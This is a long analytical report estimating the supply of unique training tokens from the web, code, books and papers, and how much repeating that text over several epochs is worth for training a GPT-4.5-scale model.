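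The low estimate is 10 trillion unique tokens, which is roughly what a developer could get from Common Crawl alone. Su and colleagues found 4.4 trillion in English, and English makes up about 45 percent of the archive's pages. If other languages yield text at the same rate, the total is 4.4 trillion divided by 0.45, or 9.8 trillion. Leaving out the lower-quality pages would reduce the total to about 7 trillion, while starting from the English Olmo 3 pool instead would raise it to 18 trillion.

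The middle estimate is for a developer that also has its own crawl. Google's index has 250 billion pages, 3.3 times the number of unique addresses in Common Crawl, and 3.3 times 9.8 trillion tokens is about 33 trillion. No developer would get every page, and a larger crawl will find more copies of text it already has, so 30 trillion is a reasonable round figure. With the more generous count from Olmo 3, a crawl half the size of Google's index, or 125 billion pages, would reach 30 trillion. If website owners had successfully withheld a quarter of the text, about 22 trillion tokens would remain.

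The high estimate is 100 trillion tokens, or 20 percent of Epoch AI's median of 510 trillion. To reach it, a developer would have to collect nearly the whole indexed web and find far fewer duplicates than researchers have found in Common Crawl. Epoch AI's interval includes even larger totals, but no public collection gives evidence that a developer could have reached them by 2025.

| Estimate | Unique usable web tokens | Main assumption |
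|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 trillion | Common Crawl only, in all languages, fully deduplicated |
| Middle | 30 trillion | A private crawl well beyond Common Crawl, with similar losses to deduplication |
| High | 100 trillion | Nearly the whole indexed web, with 20 percent of Epoch AI's raw total usable |

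## What do code, books and papers add?

A developer could probably have obtained about 2.5 trillion unique tokens from code, books and academic papers in 2024–2025 (plausible range 1 trillion to 10 trillion), compared with roughly 30 trillion from the web. Books account for most of the uncertainty, because far more of them exist than any one developer could get.

### The 2024 inventory

A simple way to estimate the size of a source is to multiply the number of documents by their average length in words, and then by 1.33, since a token is about three quarters of a word. Educating Silicon did this in 2024 for most kinds of text. For the books that Google has scanned, the calculation is:

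40 million books × 90,000 words × 1.33 tokens per word ≈ 4.8 trillion tokens

The table gives the same calculation for the other main sources.

| Source | Documents | Words each | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic papers | 180 million | 4,500 | 1.1 trillion |
| Google's scanned books | 40 million | 90,000 | 4.8 trillion |
| Books in shadow libraries | 31 million | 90,000 | 3.7 trillion |
| Every distinct book | 180 million | 90,000 | 21.6 trillion |

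Shadow libraries are websites that distribute pirated books and papers. The blog's figure for their books is 3.9 trillion tokens, slightly more than the product of its inputs.

The last row starts from Google's estimate that there were 130 million distinct titles in 2010 and adds as many as 4 million a year, including self-published books. Counting only the 0.5 million to 1 million titles a year from mainstream publishers would reduce the total to 16 or 17 trillion tokens. Anthropic also put the number of unique books in the world at about 130 million, according to Hershberger (2026), in *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on Anthropic’s Plan to Scan Every Book*. But the company had hired a former Google Books executive and could have taken the figure from Google, so this may not be independent confirmation.

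### Public code

For public code, Educating Silicon uses The Stack v2, an open collection with 775 billion tokens in its largest version. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024), in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, describe how they built it from Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of source code. The training version has 528 million files in 32 popular programming languages, with an average size of about 3,640 bytes. If a token of code takes up about 3 bytes, this gives:

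528 million files × 3,640 bytes ÷ 3 bytes per token ≈ 640 billion tokens

The other languages would account for the rest of the 775 billion.

According to the blog, the underlying archive covers all the major code hosting sites, regardless of licence, but The Stack v2 includes only the latest version of the main branch of each GitHub repository, as of September 2023. It excludes code with commercial licences and code with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Lozhkov and colleagues also cut Java from 480 to 200 gigabytes and JavaScript from 277 to 200, to keep these languages from dominating the mix. Restoring the Java and JavaScript they cut would add about 0.12 trillion tokens, at 3 bytes per token. With copyleft code, code from other hosting sites and code written since 2023, a determined developer might have reached 1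 trillion tokens.

A much larger total would require looser filters. Before the final filtering and downsampling, the 32 languages took up 6,457 gigabytes, more than three times their final size. But over a third of that was HTML, and the filters were designed to remove machine-generated files and files that mostly store data. The 2025 survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* still describes The Stack v2 as the industry standard, which suggests that no much larger public collection had replaced it by late 2025.

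Far more code is private. Educating Silicon estimates that people have written 1 trillion to 3 trillion lines of code in total, or 10 trillion to 30 trillion tokens at 10 tokens per line. Most of this code belongs to companies that have no reason to share it, and much of it has probably been lost.

### Academic papers and other documents

The count of 180 million papers starts from about 140 million in 2014 and adds 4 million to 5 million for each year since. Almost all are PDF files, many are behind paywalls, and older ones require optical character recognition (OCR) to convert page images into text. About 100 million are in shadow libraries, which would give 0.6 trillion tokens at the same average length. Open sources are much smaller. Lozhkov and colleagues got only about 30 billion tokens from the arXiv preprint server, which offers papers along with the files they were written in, after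 removing comments and bibliographies.

Patents are easier to get, but Educating Silicon puts them at only 0.2 trillion tokens. Documents from US federal courts would add about 2.7 trillion, much of it boilerplate. The courts' online system charges 10 cents a page, so the full set would cost around $1 billion, and the main free archive has only about 1 percent of it. If a quarter of YouTube's 14.7 billion public videos contain useful speech, transcribing them would give about 7 trillion tokens. But Google owns YouTube, so any other developer would have had to download several billion videos from a competitor's site. The estimates below leave out court documents and speech.

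### Checking the length of a book

The book estimates depend heavily on the blog's assumed length of 90,000 words, or 120,000 tokens, per book. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) processed 1,075,899 Harvard Library volumes that Google had scanned. The text came to 248 billion tokens with GPT-4o's tokenizer, an average of about 231,000 per volume, which is nearly twice the blog's figure.

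The kind of books Harvard keeps explains part of the gap. The volumes average 367 pages, at least 60 percent date from between 1820 and 1920, and many cover law, religion or science. Only 44 percent of the tokens are in English, and tokenizers often split text in other languages into more tokens. A different tokenizer produced 312 billion tokens from the same text. A typical modern e-book is probably shorter, so 120,000 tokens per book remains a reasonable assumption for shadow libraries and used books.

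The Harvard average may be more accurate for Google's scans, however, because the Harvard volumes are a sample of those scans, though only about 3 percent of them. At 231,000 tokens each, the 40 million scans would contain 9.2 trillion tokens, compared with the 4.8 trillion in the table.

Scanning software often adds errors to this text by mixing page numbers and running heads into sentences and garbling tables. When Cargnelutti and colleagues sorted the lines of about 860,000 volumes by type, their program labelled 13 percent as noise or broken text. The program matched its test labels only 71 percent of the time, so the true share could be quite different.

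### Which books could a developer get?

Only Google has the full set of 40 million scans. Partner libraries can retrieve digital copies of their own volumes, which is how Harvard got its collection, but Educating Silicon reports no known case of anyone copying the whole set. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore had no practical way to use it. Google would have had to consider whether it could lawfully train on copyrighted books it had scanned from libraries and never bought.

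Harvard has released 983,004 of its volumes, containing 242 billion tokens, after checking that they were in the public domain. That is less than 1 percent of the middle estimate for the web. The collection came out in June 2025, too late for GPT-4.5, and its licence at launch ruled out commercial use. Cargnelutti and colleagues were talking to other libraries that had worked with Google, so similar releases may follow.

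Pirated books were much easier to get. *Order on Fair Use* (2025), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in a lawsuit that authors brought against Anthropic, describes the company's downloads. In 2021, an Anthropic co-founder downloaded Books3, a pirated collection of 196,640 books, and at least 5 million copies from LibGen, a shadow library. In 2022, the company downloaded at least 2 million more from another shadow library, the Pirate Library Mirror. At 120,000 tokens each, the 7.2 million copies would come to about 0.86 trillion tokens before removing duplicates.

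Anthropic later turned to printed books. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's scanning project. He wrote to major publishers about licences that spring but let the conversations lapse, and his team bought used books in bulk instead. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Within about a year, the company had spent tens of millions of dollars to buy and cut up millions of books, according to the Washington Post report excerpted in *Inside an AI Start-Up’s Plan* (Price, 2026).

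These figures imply a cost of very roughly $10 per book. At that price, the 8.3 million books needed for 1 trillion tokens would cost about $80 million, which a developer spending hundreds of millions on a training run could afford. The actual cost would be higher because bulk purchases include many duplicates. Licensing would cost far more. Publishers Weekly's *Anthropic Agrees to Pay $1.5 Billion to Settle Copyright Lawsuit* mentions a deal in which HarperCollins and its authors would split $5,000 per book. At that price, licensing 8.3 million books would cost over $40 billion.

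In June 2025, the court ruled that training on the books was fair use, a legal exception that allows some copying without permission. It also allowed Anthropic to scan books it had bought, but not to build a permanent library from pirated copies. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion over the pirated books, about $3,000 per eligible work. A judge gave the settlement final approval in July 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (2026).

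The ruling makes buying and scanning the clearest legal way to get a large number of copyrighted books, at least in the United States, although other courts may disagree. But developers preparing a run in early 2024 did not have this ruling. GPT-4.5's training probably started in May 2024, when Anthropic had only just begun its scanning project, so a similar project would have helped more with models trained in 2025.

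### Why the figures do not add up to one total

The three book totals in the inventory add up to about 30 trillion tokens, more than the estimate for every book in existence, because the count of distinct books already includes those that Google and the shadow libraries have. Google's scans and the shadow libraries also overlap, though Educating Silicon expects the overlap to be far from complete, because Google scanned many historical books and the pirated collections are mostly recent e-books. Together they would hold between 40 million books (if Google had everything in the shadow libraries) and 71 million (if they had none in common).

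Shadow libraries contain many copies of the same titles. The order on fair use lists 22 pirated copies of six of the plaintiffs' books in Anthropic's library, including five copies of one book and one of another. That is an average of 3.7 copies per book, even though Anthropic seems to have removed some duplicates. Six books are a tiny sample, and books in a piracy lawsuit are probably more widely pirated than most. Still, if the same average applied to all 31 million books in shadow libraries, only about 8.5 million would be distinct, and the 3.7 trillion tokens would shrink to 1 trillion.

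Duplication seems much lower within a single research library. Cargnelutti and colleagues identified 3.8 percent of Harvard's volumes as likely near copies of others. The share across all of Google's partner libraries must be higher, because different libraries often own the same books.

Code, books and papers only partly overlap with the web estimates. The low and middle estimates mostly exclude PDF files, so most papers and books are additional to them. Web crawls pick up some code, but text filters can remove much of it. For example, C4's rule against lines without closing punctuation would delete most lines of a typical program.

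The Stack v2 overlaps with the web in a different way, through text that Lozhkov and colleagues added to the code. The additions come to 138 billion tokens, for a total of 913 billion, and include Wikipedia, answers from the programming site Stack Overflow, and mathematical pages from Common Crawl. A developer with a good web collection would already have much of this text, so the estimates here use only the 775 billion tokens of code.

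### Why these sources may matter more than their size suggests

Training on code teaches models skills that ordinary web text covers poorly. Lozhkov and colleagues used their collection to train StarCoder2, a family of code models. The 3-billion-parameter model outperformed the project's earlier 15-billion-parameter model. The new collection was four times the size of the old one, but the team also changed the model's design and trained for longer than is compute-optimal, so the better data explains only part of the improvement.

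Code may also substitute for other text. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments in which adding code made up for cutting the amount of text by up to 75 percent. Near 1e26 FLOP, however, there is too little public code to replace that much text. Replacing three quarters of a 40-trillion-token collection would take 30 trillion tokens of code, about 30 times what is publicly available.

Books offer long, carefully edited passages that stay on one subject. More than 629,000 of the Harvard volumes have over 100,000 tokens each, and Cargnelutti and colleagues suggest that they would be useful for training models to handle long documents. According to the order on fair use, Anthropic became convinced that books were the most cost-effective way to build a world-class model. This belief had some support, because the company had tested different selections of books, but it has not published the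 results. The alternatives in the order include paying staff to write good examples, which would be expensive, so the comparison doesn't show how many web tokens a book token is worth. Anthropic also used only a fraction of its scanned books in each of the two training mixes that the order describes as containing them.

Other evidence suggests that curated text is not always better. Villalobos and colleagues cite a study of The Pile, a collection of web text, books, papers and code, in which raising the web's share to between 40 and 70 percent substantially improved performance. The remaining 30 to 60 percent still came from other sources. At the scale of GPT-4.5, a developer with 30 trillion tokens of web text and 2.5 trillion from code, books and papers would have to repeat the smaller sources many times or leave out most of the web to come close to that share.

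### Low, middle and high additions

The low estimate is 1 trillion tokens. It assumes a developer used The Stack v2 or a similar code dataset, about 17 million openly available papers, and fewer than a million public-domain or purchased books.

The middle estimate is 2.5 trillion tokens: 1 trillion from code, 1 trillion from books and 0.5 trillion from papers. The figure for papers is slightly less than the shadow libraries hold. The figure for books equals about 8 million distinct titles, which is roughly what the shadow libraries may hold after deduplication and probably more than Anthropic collected. A developer that avoided pirated copies would have needed a very large scanning project and extensive access to paywalled papers to reach this total in time.

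The high estimate is 10 trillion tokens, and only Google could have come close to it. It includes nearly every academic paper and about 8 trillion tokens of books. The book figure applies the Harvard average to Google's 40 million scans, with a modest reduction for duplicates. Epoch AI's 2022 estimate of about 5 trillion tokens for curated sources is between the middle and high estimates.

The table gives the additions in trillions of unique tokens. The last column adds each to the corresponding web estimate.

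| Estimate | Code | Papers | Books | Total addition | With web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 11 |
| Middle | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 32.5 |
| High | 1 | 1 | 8 | 10 | 110 |

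## How far can repetition stretch a text collection?

A developer who runs short of fresh text can train on the same text again. In experiments, four epochs on a collection improved a model almost as much as one epoch on four times as much fresh text, and later epochs helped progressively less. But the largest experiments comparing repeated with fresh text used only about a hundredth of the tokens that a GPT-4.5-class run would need.

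### The experiments behind the four-epoch rule

The main evidence comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared in 2023. The team trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens. They used web text from C4 and repeated some experiments on OSCAR, a noisier collection.

"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" measured the effect of repetition by keeping the model size and the number of training tokens fixed while varying the number of unique tokens. In one set of eight runs, each training an 8.7-billion-parameter model on 178 billion tokens, the data ranged from entirely fresh text to 4 billion unique tokens repeated for 44 epochs. The four-epoch run used 44 billion unique tokens, and its final loss was only 0.5 percent higher than that of the run on fresh text. In a separate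 test on 19 language tasks, scores did not drop significantly until after about four epochs.

All losses in this section are measured on text the model had not seen. At 44 epochs, this loss began to rise partway through training because the model was overfitting. Memorising the training text lowered its loss on that text but raised its loss on unseen text.

### The formula for effective data

Muennighoff and colleagues summarised their results by replacing the number of training tokens in the Chinchilla loss equation with an effective number, D′. This is the amount of fresh text that would be as useful as the repeated text:

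D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens. R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, or the number of epochs minus one. R* is a constant that determines how quickly repeated text loses value, and e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. Fitting the formula to 182 training runs gave an R* of 15.39.

The formula assumes that the model learns a fixed percentage less from each pass than from the one before, about 6 percent with this R*. The passes form a geometric series, and the exponential closely approximates its sum. When R is small, D′ nearly equals the number of training tokens. As R grows, D′ approaches U × (1 + R*), so a collection can never be worth more than about 16.4 times its size.

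For four epochs, R is 3 and e^(−3/15.39) is 0.823, which gives:

D′ = U × (1 + 15.39 × 0.177) ≈ 3.7 × U

Four epochs on 10 trillion unique tokens would be worth about 37 trillion fresh tokens. Ten epochs would be worth about 78 trillion, and fifteen about 102 trillion. The fourth epoch adds 85 percent as much as another 10 trillion fresh tokens would, and the fifteenth adds 42 percent.

The formula cannot represent harm from repetition, because D′ never falls as R rises. Before fitting it, the team removed most runs in which more epochs or parameters had raised the loss. In *Musings on Text Data Wall*, Nesov treats 60 repetitions as the point where results start to worsen, but that figure comes from small models trained on 100 million unique tokens, so it is a poor guide to larger runs.

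### Does repetition change the best model size?

Muennighoff and colleagues assumed that parameters beyond the best number for the unique text lose value with the same kind of decay as repeated text. Their fit gave a constant of 5.3 for parameters, compared with 15.4 for text. Extra parameters therefore lose value faster than extra epochs, so a developer short of text should use a smaller model and train it for longer.

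*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* compared two ways to split 9.3e21 FLOP between model size and training tokens, using 25 billion unique tokens. The Chinchilla split, an 8.67-billion-parameter model trained for 7.1 epochs, reached a loss of 2.376. The paper's own split, a 6.34-billion-parameter model trained for 9.7 epochs, reached a lower loss of 2.359. The smaller model used 38 training tokens per parameter, compared with about 21 for the larger one.

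*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. It points out that the earlier team took its single-epoch constants from DeepMind's Chinchilla data rather than from its own runs. Those constants explained only 71 percent of the variation in the team's 29 single-epoch runs, while refitted constants explained 99 percent. Refitting also raised the decay constant for parameters from 5.3 to 3,294, which means that extra parameters hardly lose value. The same law then favours larger models and fewer epochs.

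Their own experiments also favor larger models. With 500 million unique tokens and 2e19 FLOP, a 2.2-billion-parameter model trained for three epochs reached a perplexity of 17.7, compared with 20.4 for a 700-million-parameter model trained for ten. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. But they used the same learning rate for every model size, which may have suited the larger models better. Their reanalysis also doesn't explain why the smaller model won in the earlier team's direct test, which used over 400 times as much compute.

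A third study falls between the two. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, estimate that the best ratio for a fixed collection is 16 to 24 training tokens per parameter, slightly below their figure of 25 for fresh text. They would split additional compute about equally between parameters and epochs.

It is reasonable to leave the ratio unchanged for a run of only a few epochs. Even in the test that favoured a smaller model, the better split used only 36 percent more training tokens at more than seven epochs.

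### Filtering first, then repeating

Repetition also affects how strictly a developer should filter. Muennighoff and colleagues started with 178 billion tokens and kept the quarter that a model trained on Wikipedia could predict best. They then trained a 4.2-billion-parameter model on this text for almost two epochs, or 84 billion tokens in total. It did better on the language tasks than a model trained for one pass over 84 billion unfiltered tokens.

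Nesov describes this as keeping the better half of a collection and repeating it twice. He suggests that a developer with 250 trillion tokens might do better to select 50 trillion and repeat them five times. The experiment supports this suggestion less strongly than it seems to, because the filtered text came from a pool twice the size of the unfiltered text. It therefore did not test the effect of discarding text that the run could have used.

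Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) did test this in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*. They trained 12.6-billion-parameter models on 252 billion tokens, using either one pass over a loosely filtered web collection or ten passes over the best tenth of it. The repeated text gave better average results on 22 tasks, provided they doubled the weight decay, a setting that shrinks the model's parameters slightly at each step. However, ten passes scored lower (0.523) than one pass over the same amount of fresh, strictly filtered text (0.550).

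The advantage of strict filtering disappears with enough repetition. In experiments on models trained with images and captions, *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) found that training on unfiltered data worked better than training on the best tenth once the model had seen each example in that tenth about 32 times. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) argues that with enough compute, web text is best left unfiltered. In its experiments, large models could learn from very noisy text without much harm.

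A developer can also repeat good documents more often than mediocre ones. When Fang and colleagues chose 138 billion training tokens from a pool of 280 billion, they got the best results by including more copies of documents that ranked higher for quality. This uses more of the collection than strict filtering does.

### The objection from scale

All these experiments used far less text than a GPT-4.5-class run. A reader argues in the comments on *Slowdown After 2028* that very large collections may already repeat the same content, even if no two documents are copies. A model might learn little more from twenty explanations of the Schrödinger equation than from reading ten explanations twice. If so, a collection of 10 trillion tokens might be usefully repeated far fewer times than one of 100 billion.

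One reply is that ordinary scaling laws already include this redundancy. The loss falls slowly as text grows partly because new text overlaps with old text. Another is that even repetitive text contains rare facts, and a model may need to see a fact many times to learn it. Both are good reasons to expect more text to keep helping, but we can't use either to estimate how much a second pass over 10 trillion tokens would help.

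Muennighoff and colleagues found the same trend on OSCAR, which contains more duplicates than C4. The best number of epochs for a small model was 59 whether or not they deduplicated C4 further. But the C4 test used only 100 million tokens, and a sample that small would contain few of the overlaps found across a whole web collection.

Overlaps in meaning are harder to remove. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared how training on a text and on its translation would change a model's parameters. In weaker models, the two changes were often no more alike than those from unrelated texts, but they were much more alike in more capable models, so the translation acted more like a second copy.

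The team also measured how similar each of 192 million web documents was to its nearest neighbour in meaning. Similarity rose steadily as they enlarged the sample, then rose much faster once it passed about 10 million documents. They propose a simple model of the result:

effective documents = n / (1 + ρ × n/K)

Here n is the number of documents in the training run, K is the number of distinct meanings among them, and ρ is the share of the training signal that documents with the same meaning have in common. If n equals K and ρ is one half, the effective number of documents is two thirds of n. ρ rises as models improve, so the same collection is effectively smaller for a better model.

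This supports the objection, but the team could not test it directly. Their models had 34 million to 344 million parameters, too few to recognise most translations, so they repeated exact documents instead, which they call a worst case. The effect would also reduce the value of additional fresh text, since much of that would overlap with the collection too. It therefore casts as much doubt on collecting more web pages as on repeating those already collected.

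### What later experiments found

Lovelace and colleagues refitted the effective-data formula to their own training runs and to the earlier team's. The table shows how many collections' worth of fresh text each value of R* implies.

| Runs used for the fit | R* | 2 epochs | 4 epochs | 10 epochs | 15 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues, original fit | 15.4 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 7.8 | 10.2 |
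| The same team's runs, refitted | 23.8 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 8.5 | 11.6 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, standard weight decay | 7.8 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 6.3 | 7.5 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, strong weight decay | 14.0 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 7.6 | 9.8 |

The value of four epochs hardly changes, while the value of fifteen varies by more than half. But the formula fits the standard weight-decay runs poorly because some of those models got worse with more repetition.

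Chai and Xiong estimated the value of repeated tokens without the formula. They trained each model size on different amounts of fresh text, then found the amount that matched the loss of each repeated run. A token in the second epoch was worth 87 to 102 percent of a fresh one. In one set of four-epoch runs on 1 billion unique tokens, the repeated tokens were worth 81 percent of fresh ones for a 59-million-parameter model and 59 percent for a 1-billion-parameter model. Four epochs on the collection were therefore worth 3.4 times its size in fresh text for the small model and 2.8 times for the large one.

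These values fall with model size because the larger model had less unique text per parameter. Chai and Xiong found that the extra loss from repetition depended mainly on one quantity:

z = R × N/U

N is the number of parameters, and R and U have the same meanings as in the effective-data formula. The extra loss grew almost in proportion to z. With a fixed collection, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to 4 for a 2-billion-parameter one. The best number barely changed when the collection grew along with the model.

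That is encouraging for large runs, because a developer with a much larger model would also have a much larger collection. A dense model trained for four epochs at the Chinchilla ratio has 5 unique tokens per parameter, whatever its size. This is between the 17 and 1 in Chai and Xiong's two examples, so a value of about three collections would fit their results.

They also define a critical number of epochs, at which repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones on average. It is about 5.5 at 20 training tokens per parameter and 10 at 300. The original effective-data formula would put it at about 25. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) proves that larger collections tolerate more epochs in linear regression, but this is a much simpler kind of model, so the proof does not establish the same for language models.

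### Stronger regularisation

Weight decay is a form of regularisation, meaning a change to training that discourages memorisation. Lovelace and colleagues found that increasing weight decay tenfold cut their measure of overfitting by about 70 percent. The increase made single-epoch training slightly worse, so it helped only when compute was large enough relative to the amount of text. With 250 million unique tokens and 1e19 FLOP, it lowered the best perplexity from 23.1 to 20.3.

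Fang and colleagues saw the same pattern in their much larger models. Doubling weight decay slightly reduced the score when training for one epoch, but raised it from 0.489 to 0.523 when training for ten. They suggest increasing weight decay with the square root of the number of epochs.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) combines repetition and regularisation with larger models and ensembles, which pool the predictions of several separately trained models. With 200 million tokens, its best method matched a baseline that had 5.17 times as much text. This result assumes unlimited compute, so a developer with a fixed budget could not expect the same gain. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports further improvements from raising weight decay and hiding part of the input during training.

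How a developer schedules repeated text also matters. Chai and Xiong found that training on one part of a collection several times before moving to the next gave much worse results than spreading the repeats across the whole run. Concentrating the repeats on fewer documents also hurt results.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Sparse models are more sensitive to repetition than dense ones. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared sparse and dense models with the same number of active parameters, from 80 million to 1 billion. The largest sparse model had 8.5 billion total parameters. Dense models began to get slightly worse at eight epochs and sparse models at four. The sparse models were still better than the dense ones up to 16 epochs, but were worse by 32.

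The damage from repetition tracked total parameters rather than active ones. One reason may be that the router's assignment of tokens to experts stabilizes early. In the team's models, most assignments were stable after a tenth of the training run. Each expert then trains repeatedly on mainly its own part of the collection.

This matters for the sparse designs considered earlier. At 3e26 FLOP, a model with one eighth of its parameters active would have about 7.3 trillion parameters in total. If its 55 trillion training tokens came from four epochs over the same text, it would have fewer than 2 unique tokens per parameter, compared with 5 for a dense model.

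Jha and colleagues reduced the damage from repetition with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the model during training. With strong regularisation of this kind, sparse models beat dense ones even after 64 epochs, although no method worked as well as training on fresh text. Weight decay made little difference, but they tried settings only up to 0.4, while Lovelace and colleagues got their large improvement at 1.0.

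### What remains untested at tens of trillions of tokens

The largest comparison here between repeated and fresh text is from Fang and colleagues, whose runs used about 1.9e22 FLOP. A run of 3e26 FLOP would use almost 16,000 times as much. The fitted laws give very different answers when extrapolated that far. As a test case, suppose a developer trains a dense model with 1.6 trillion parameters for four epochs on 8 trillion unique tokens.

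Lovelace and colleagues treat repeated tokens as fresh but add a separate penalty for overfitting. They give a simple version with one fitted constant and a more flexible one with four. The table compares the penalty in this case with the reduction in loss that the same fit predicts from training on 32 trillion fresh tokens instead of 8 trillion.

| Weight decay | Version | Penalty | Reduction from fresh text |
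|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | One constant | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| Standard | Four constants | 0.50 | 0.007 |
| Strong | One constant | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Strong | Four constants | 0.0005 | 0.002 |

In the first three rows, four epochs would be worse than one, while in the last row repetition would do almost no harm. The four-constant version fits the small experiments best at both weight-decay settings, yet its penalties at the two settings differ by a factor of about 1,000. Lovelace and colleagues caution that they cannot confirm their exponents at the scale of leading models.

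One older run suggests that the highest penalty is wrong. A 120-billion-parameter model in the 2022 Galactica family was trained for 4.25 epochs on 106 billion unique tokens of mostly scientific text. The same four-constant fit gives it a penalty of about 0.7, which should have raised its loss sharply. According to Muennighoff and colleagues, the Galactica models' loss on unseen text kept falling until a small rise at the start of the fifth epoch. Four epochs were therefore useful at that size, but we can't tell how useful without a matching run on fresh text.

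Chai and Xiong's results also may not hold at this scale. The critical number of epochs barely changed across their models, which ranged from 23 million to 361 million parameters. Over that range, the embedding table's share of the model fell from 53 percent to 15 percent, which by their equation cut the penalty almost in half. In larger models that share is already small, so it can't fall much further. If the penalty stops shrinking while the benefit of extra text continues to fall, repeated text will be worth less in a very large model than in a small one.

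Settling this would take at least two large runs with the same model and number of training tokens, one on fresh text and one on repeated text. It would also require testing strong weight decay and dropout on models with hundreds of billions of parameters, including sparse ones. Until then, a plausible estimate is that four epochs on a collection are worth one epoch on 2.8 to 3.7 times as much fresh text, with the lower end more appropriate for sparse models. Estimates for ten or more epochs are too uncertain to use in planning a large run.

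## Would the available text have been enough?

For a dense model, the text would probably have been enough at all three reference budgets, assuming the developer had about 32.5 trillion unique tokens (the middle estimate of supply) and was willing to repeat some of them at the largest budget. At 3e26 FLOP, the best guess for GPT-4.5's training compute, the Chinchilla rule gives 32 trillion tokens, so one pass over the whole collection would have been just enough. A very sparse model near the top of the compute range would have needed more tokens than even four passes would provide.

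### Demand and supply in one table

The table gives the unique tokens each design needs, in trillions. In the one-pass rows, this is also the number of training tokens. The word in brackets names the smallest supply estimate that covers the need: low (11 trillion), middle (32.5 trillion) or high (110 trillion).

| Budget | Passes | 20-to-1 rule | Llama 3's law | 1/8 active | 1/32 active | 1/32 active, high case |
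|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e26 FLOP | One | 18 (middle) | 28 (middle) | 32 (middle) | 45 (high) | 63 (high) |
| | Four | 7 (low) | 10 (low) | 11 (middle) | 16 (middle) | 23 (middle) |
| 3e26 FLOP | One | 32 (middle) | 49 (high) | 55 (high) | 77 (high) | 110 (high) |
| | Four | 11 (middle) | 18 (middle) | 20 (middle) | 28 (middle) | 39 (high) |
| 5e26 FLOP | One | 41 (high) | 65 (high) | 71 (high) | 100 (high) | 141 (none) |
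| | Four | 15 (middle) | 23 (middle) | 25 (middle) | 36 (high) | 51 (high) |

The columns for models with 1/8 and 1/32 of their parameters active start from a dense ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. The high case starts from 40, close to Meta's published figure. A model with 1/8 of its parameters active and a dense ratio of 40 needs as much text as the "1/32 active" column shows, because both come to 120 tokens per active parameter.

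If repeated tokens were as good as fresh ones, the four-pass figures would be a quarter of the one-pass figures. The table instead divides the one-pass figures by 2.8, the cautious end of the range for what four passes are worth. Dividing by 3.7, the favourable end, would lower every four-pass figure by about a quarter. The two cells that show 11 would then fall within the low estimate, and the cells that show 36 and 39 within the middle one.

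The middle estimate of available text covers 4 of the 15 combinations of budget and design with one pass, and 12 with four passes. The low estimate covers none with one pass and 2 with four. The high estimate covers all 15 with four passes, and all but the one requiring the most text with one pass.

Training on repeated text also uses compute. Four passes over 6.5 trillion tokens (the unrounded figure behind the 7 in the table) come to 26 trillion training tokens, compared with 18 trillion for a run on fresh text. A developer with a fixed budget would do better to stop at 18 trillion, after slightly less than three passes. By the formula from Muennighoff and colleagues, those tokens would be worth about 96 percent as many fresh ones. Interpolating between the two-epoch and four-epoch results that Chai and Xiong report for a 1-billion-parameter model gives about 85 percent. So "enough" in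 the four-pass rows means enough to come close to a run on fresh text, with a small loss whose cost can be estimated using the calculation below.

Some of the one-pass shortfalls are also minor. The dense 5e26 run needs 41 trillion tokens, so a developer with 32.5 trillion would have to train on about a quarter of the collection twice. Chai and Xiong tested heavier repetition on models with 45 million to 1.2 billion parameters, drawing half of the training tokens from text that each model saw twice. At 20 training tokens per parameter, this raised the loss by at most 0.004 bits per byte, a measure that does not depend on the tokenizer. Drawing half from text seen eight times raised it by 0.022 to 0.034. These models were much smaller than the one in the 5e26 run, but seeing a quarter of a collection twice is unlikely to matter much at any size.

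### A dense 1e26 run on text in many languages

The easiest case is a dense model trained with 1e26 FLOP on text in every language the developer could collect. Under the Chinchilla rule, the model has 0.91 trillion parameters and trains on 18.3 trillion tokens. That is 56 percent of the middle collection, so the developer could discard the worst 44 percent and train on the rest once.

Even the low estimate of 11 trillion tokens would nearly be enough. Training on 18.3 trillion tokens would take about 1.7 passes over that text, so 7.3 trillion of the tokens would be repeats. If each repeat is worth 0.87 of a fresh token, the low end of the range Chai and Xiong give for a second epoch, the run would be equivalent to training on about 17.3 trillion fresh tokens, 5 percent less than the rule gives. Under Meta's law, which gives 28 trillion tokens, the developer would need two and a half passes.

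The mix of languages is the weak point, since only about 45 percent of the web text would be in English. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each non-English token counts as half an English one. The middle collection's 30 trillion web tokens would then count as about 22 trillion English ones, or 24 trillion with code, books and papers added, which is still more than the 18.3 trillion needed. The low collection would count as only about 8 trillion, so the developer would need a little over two passes through it.

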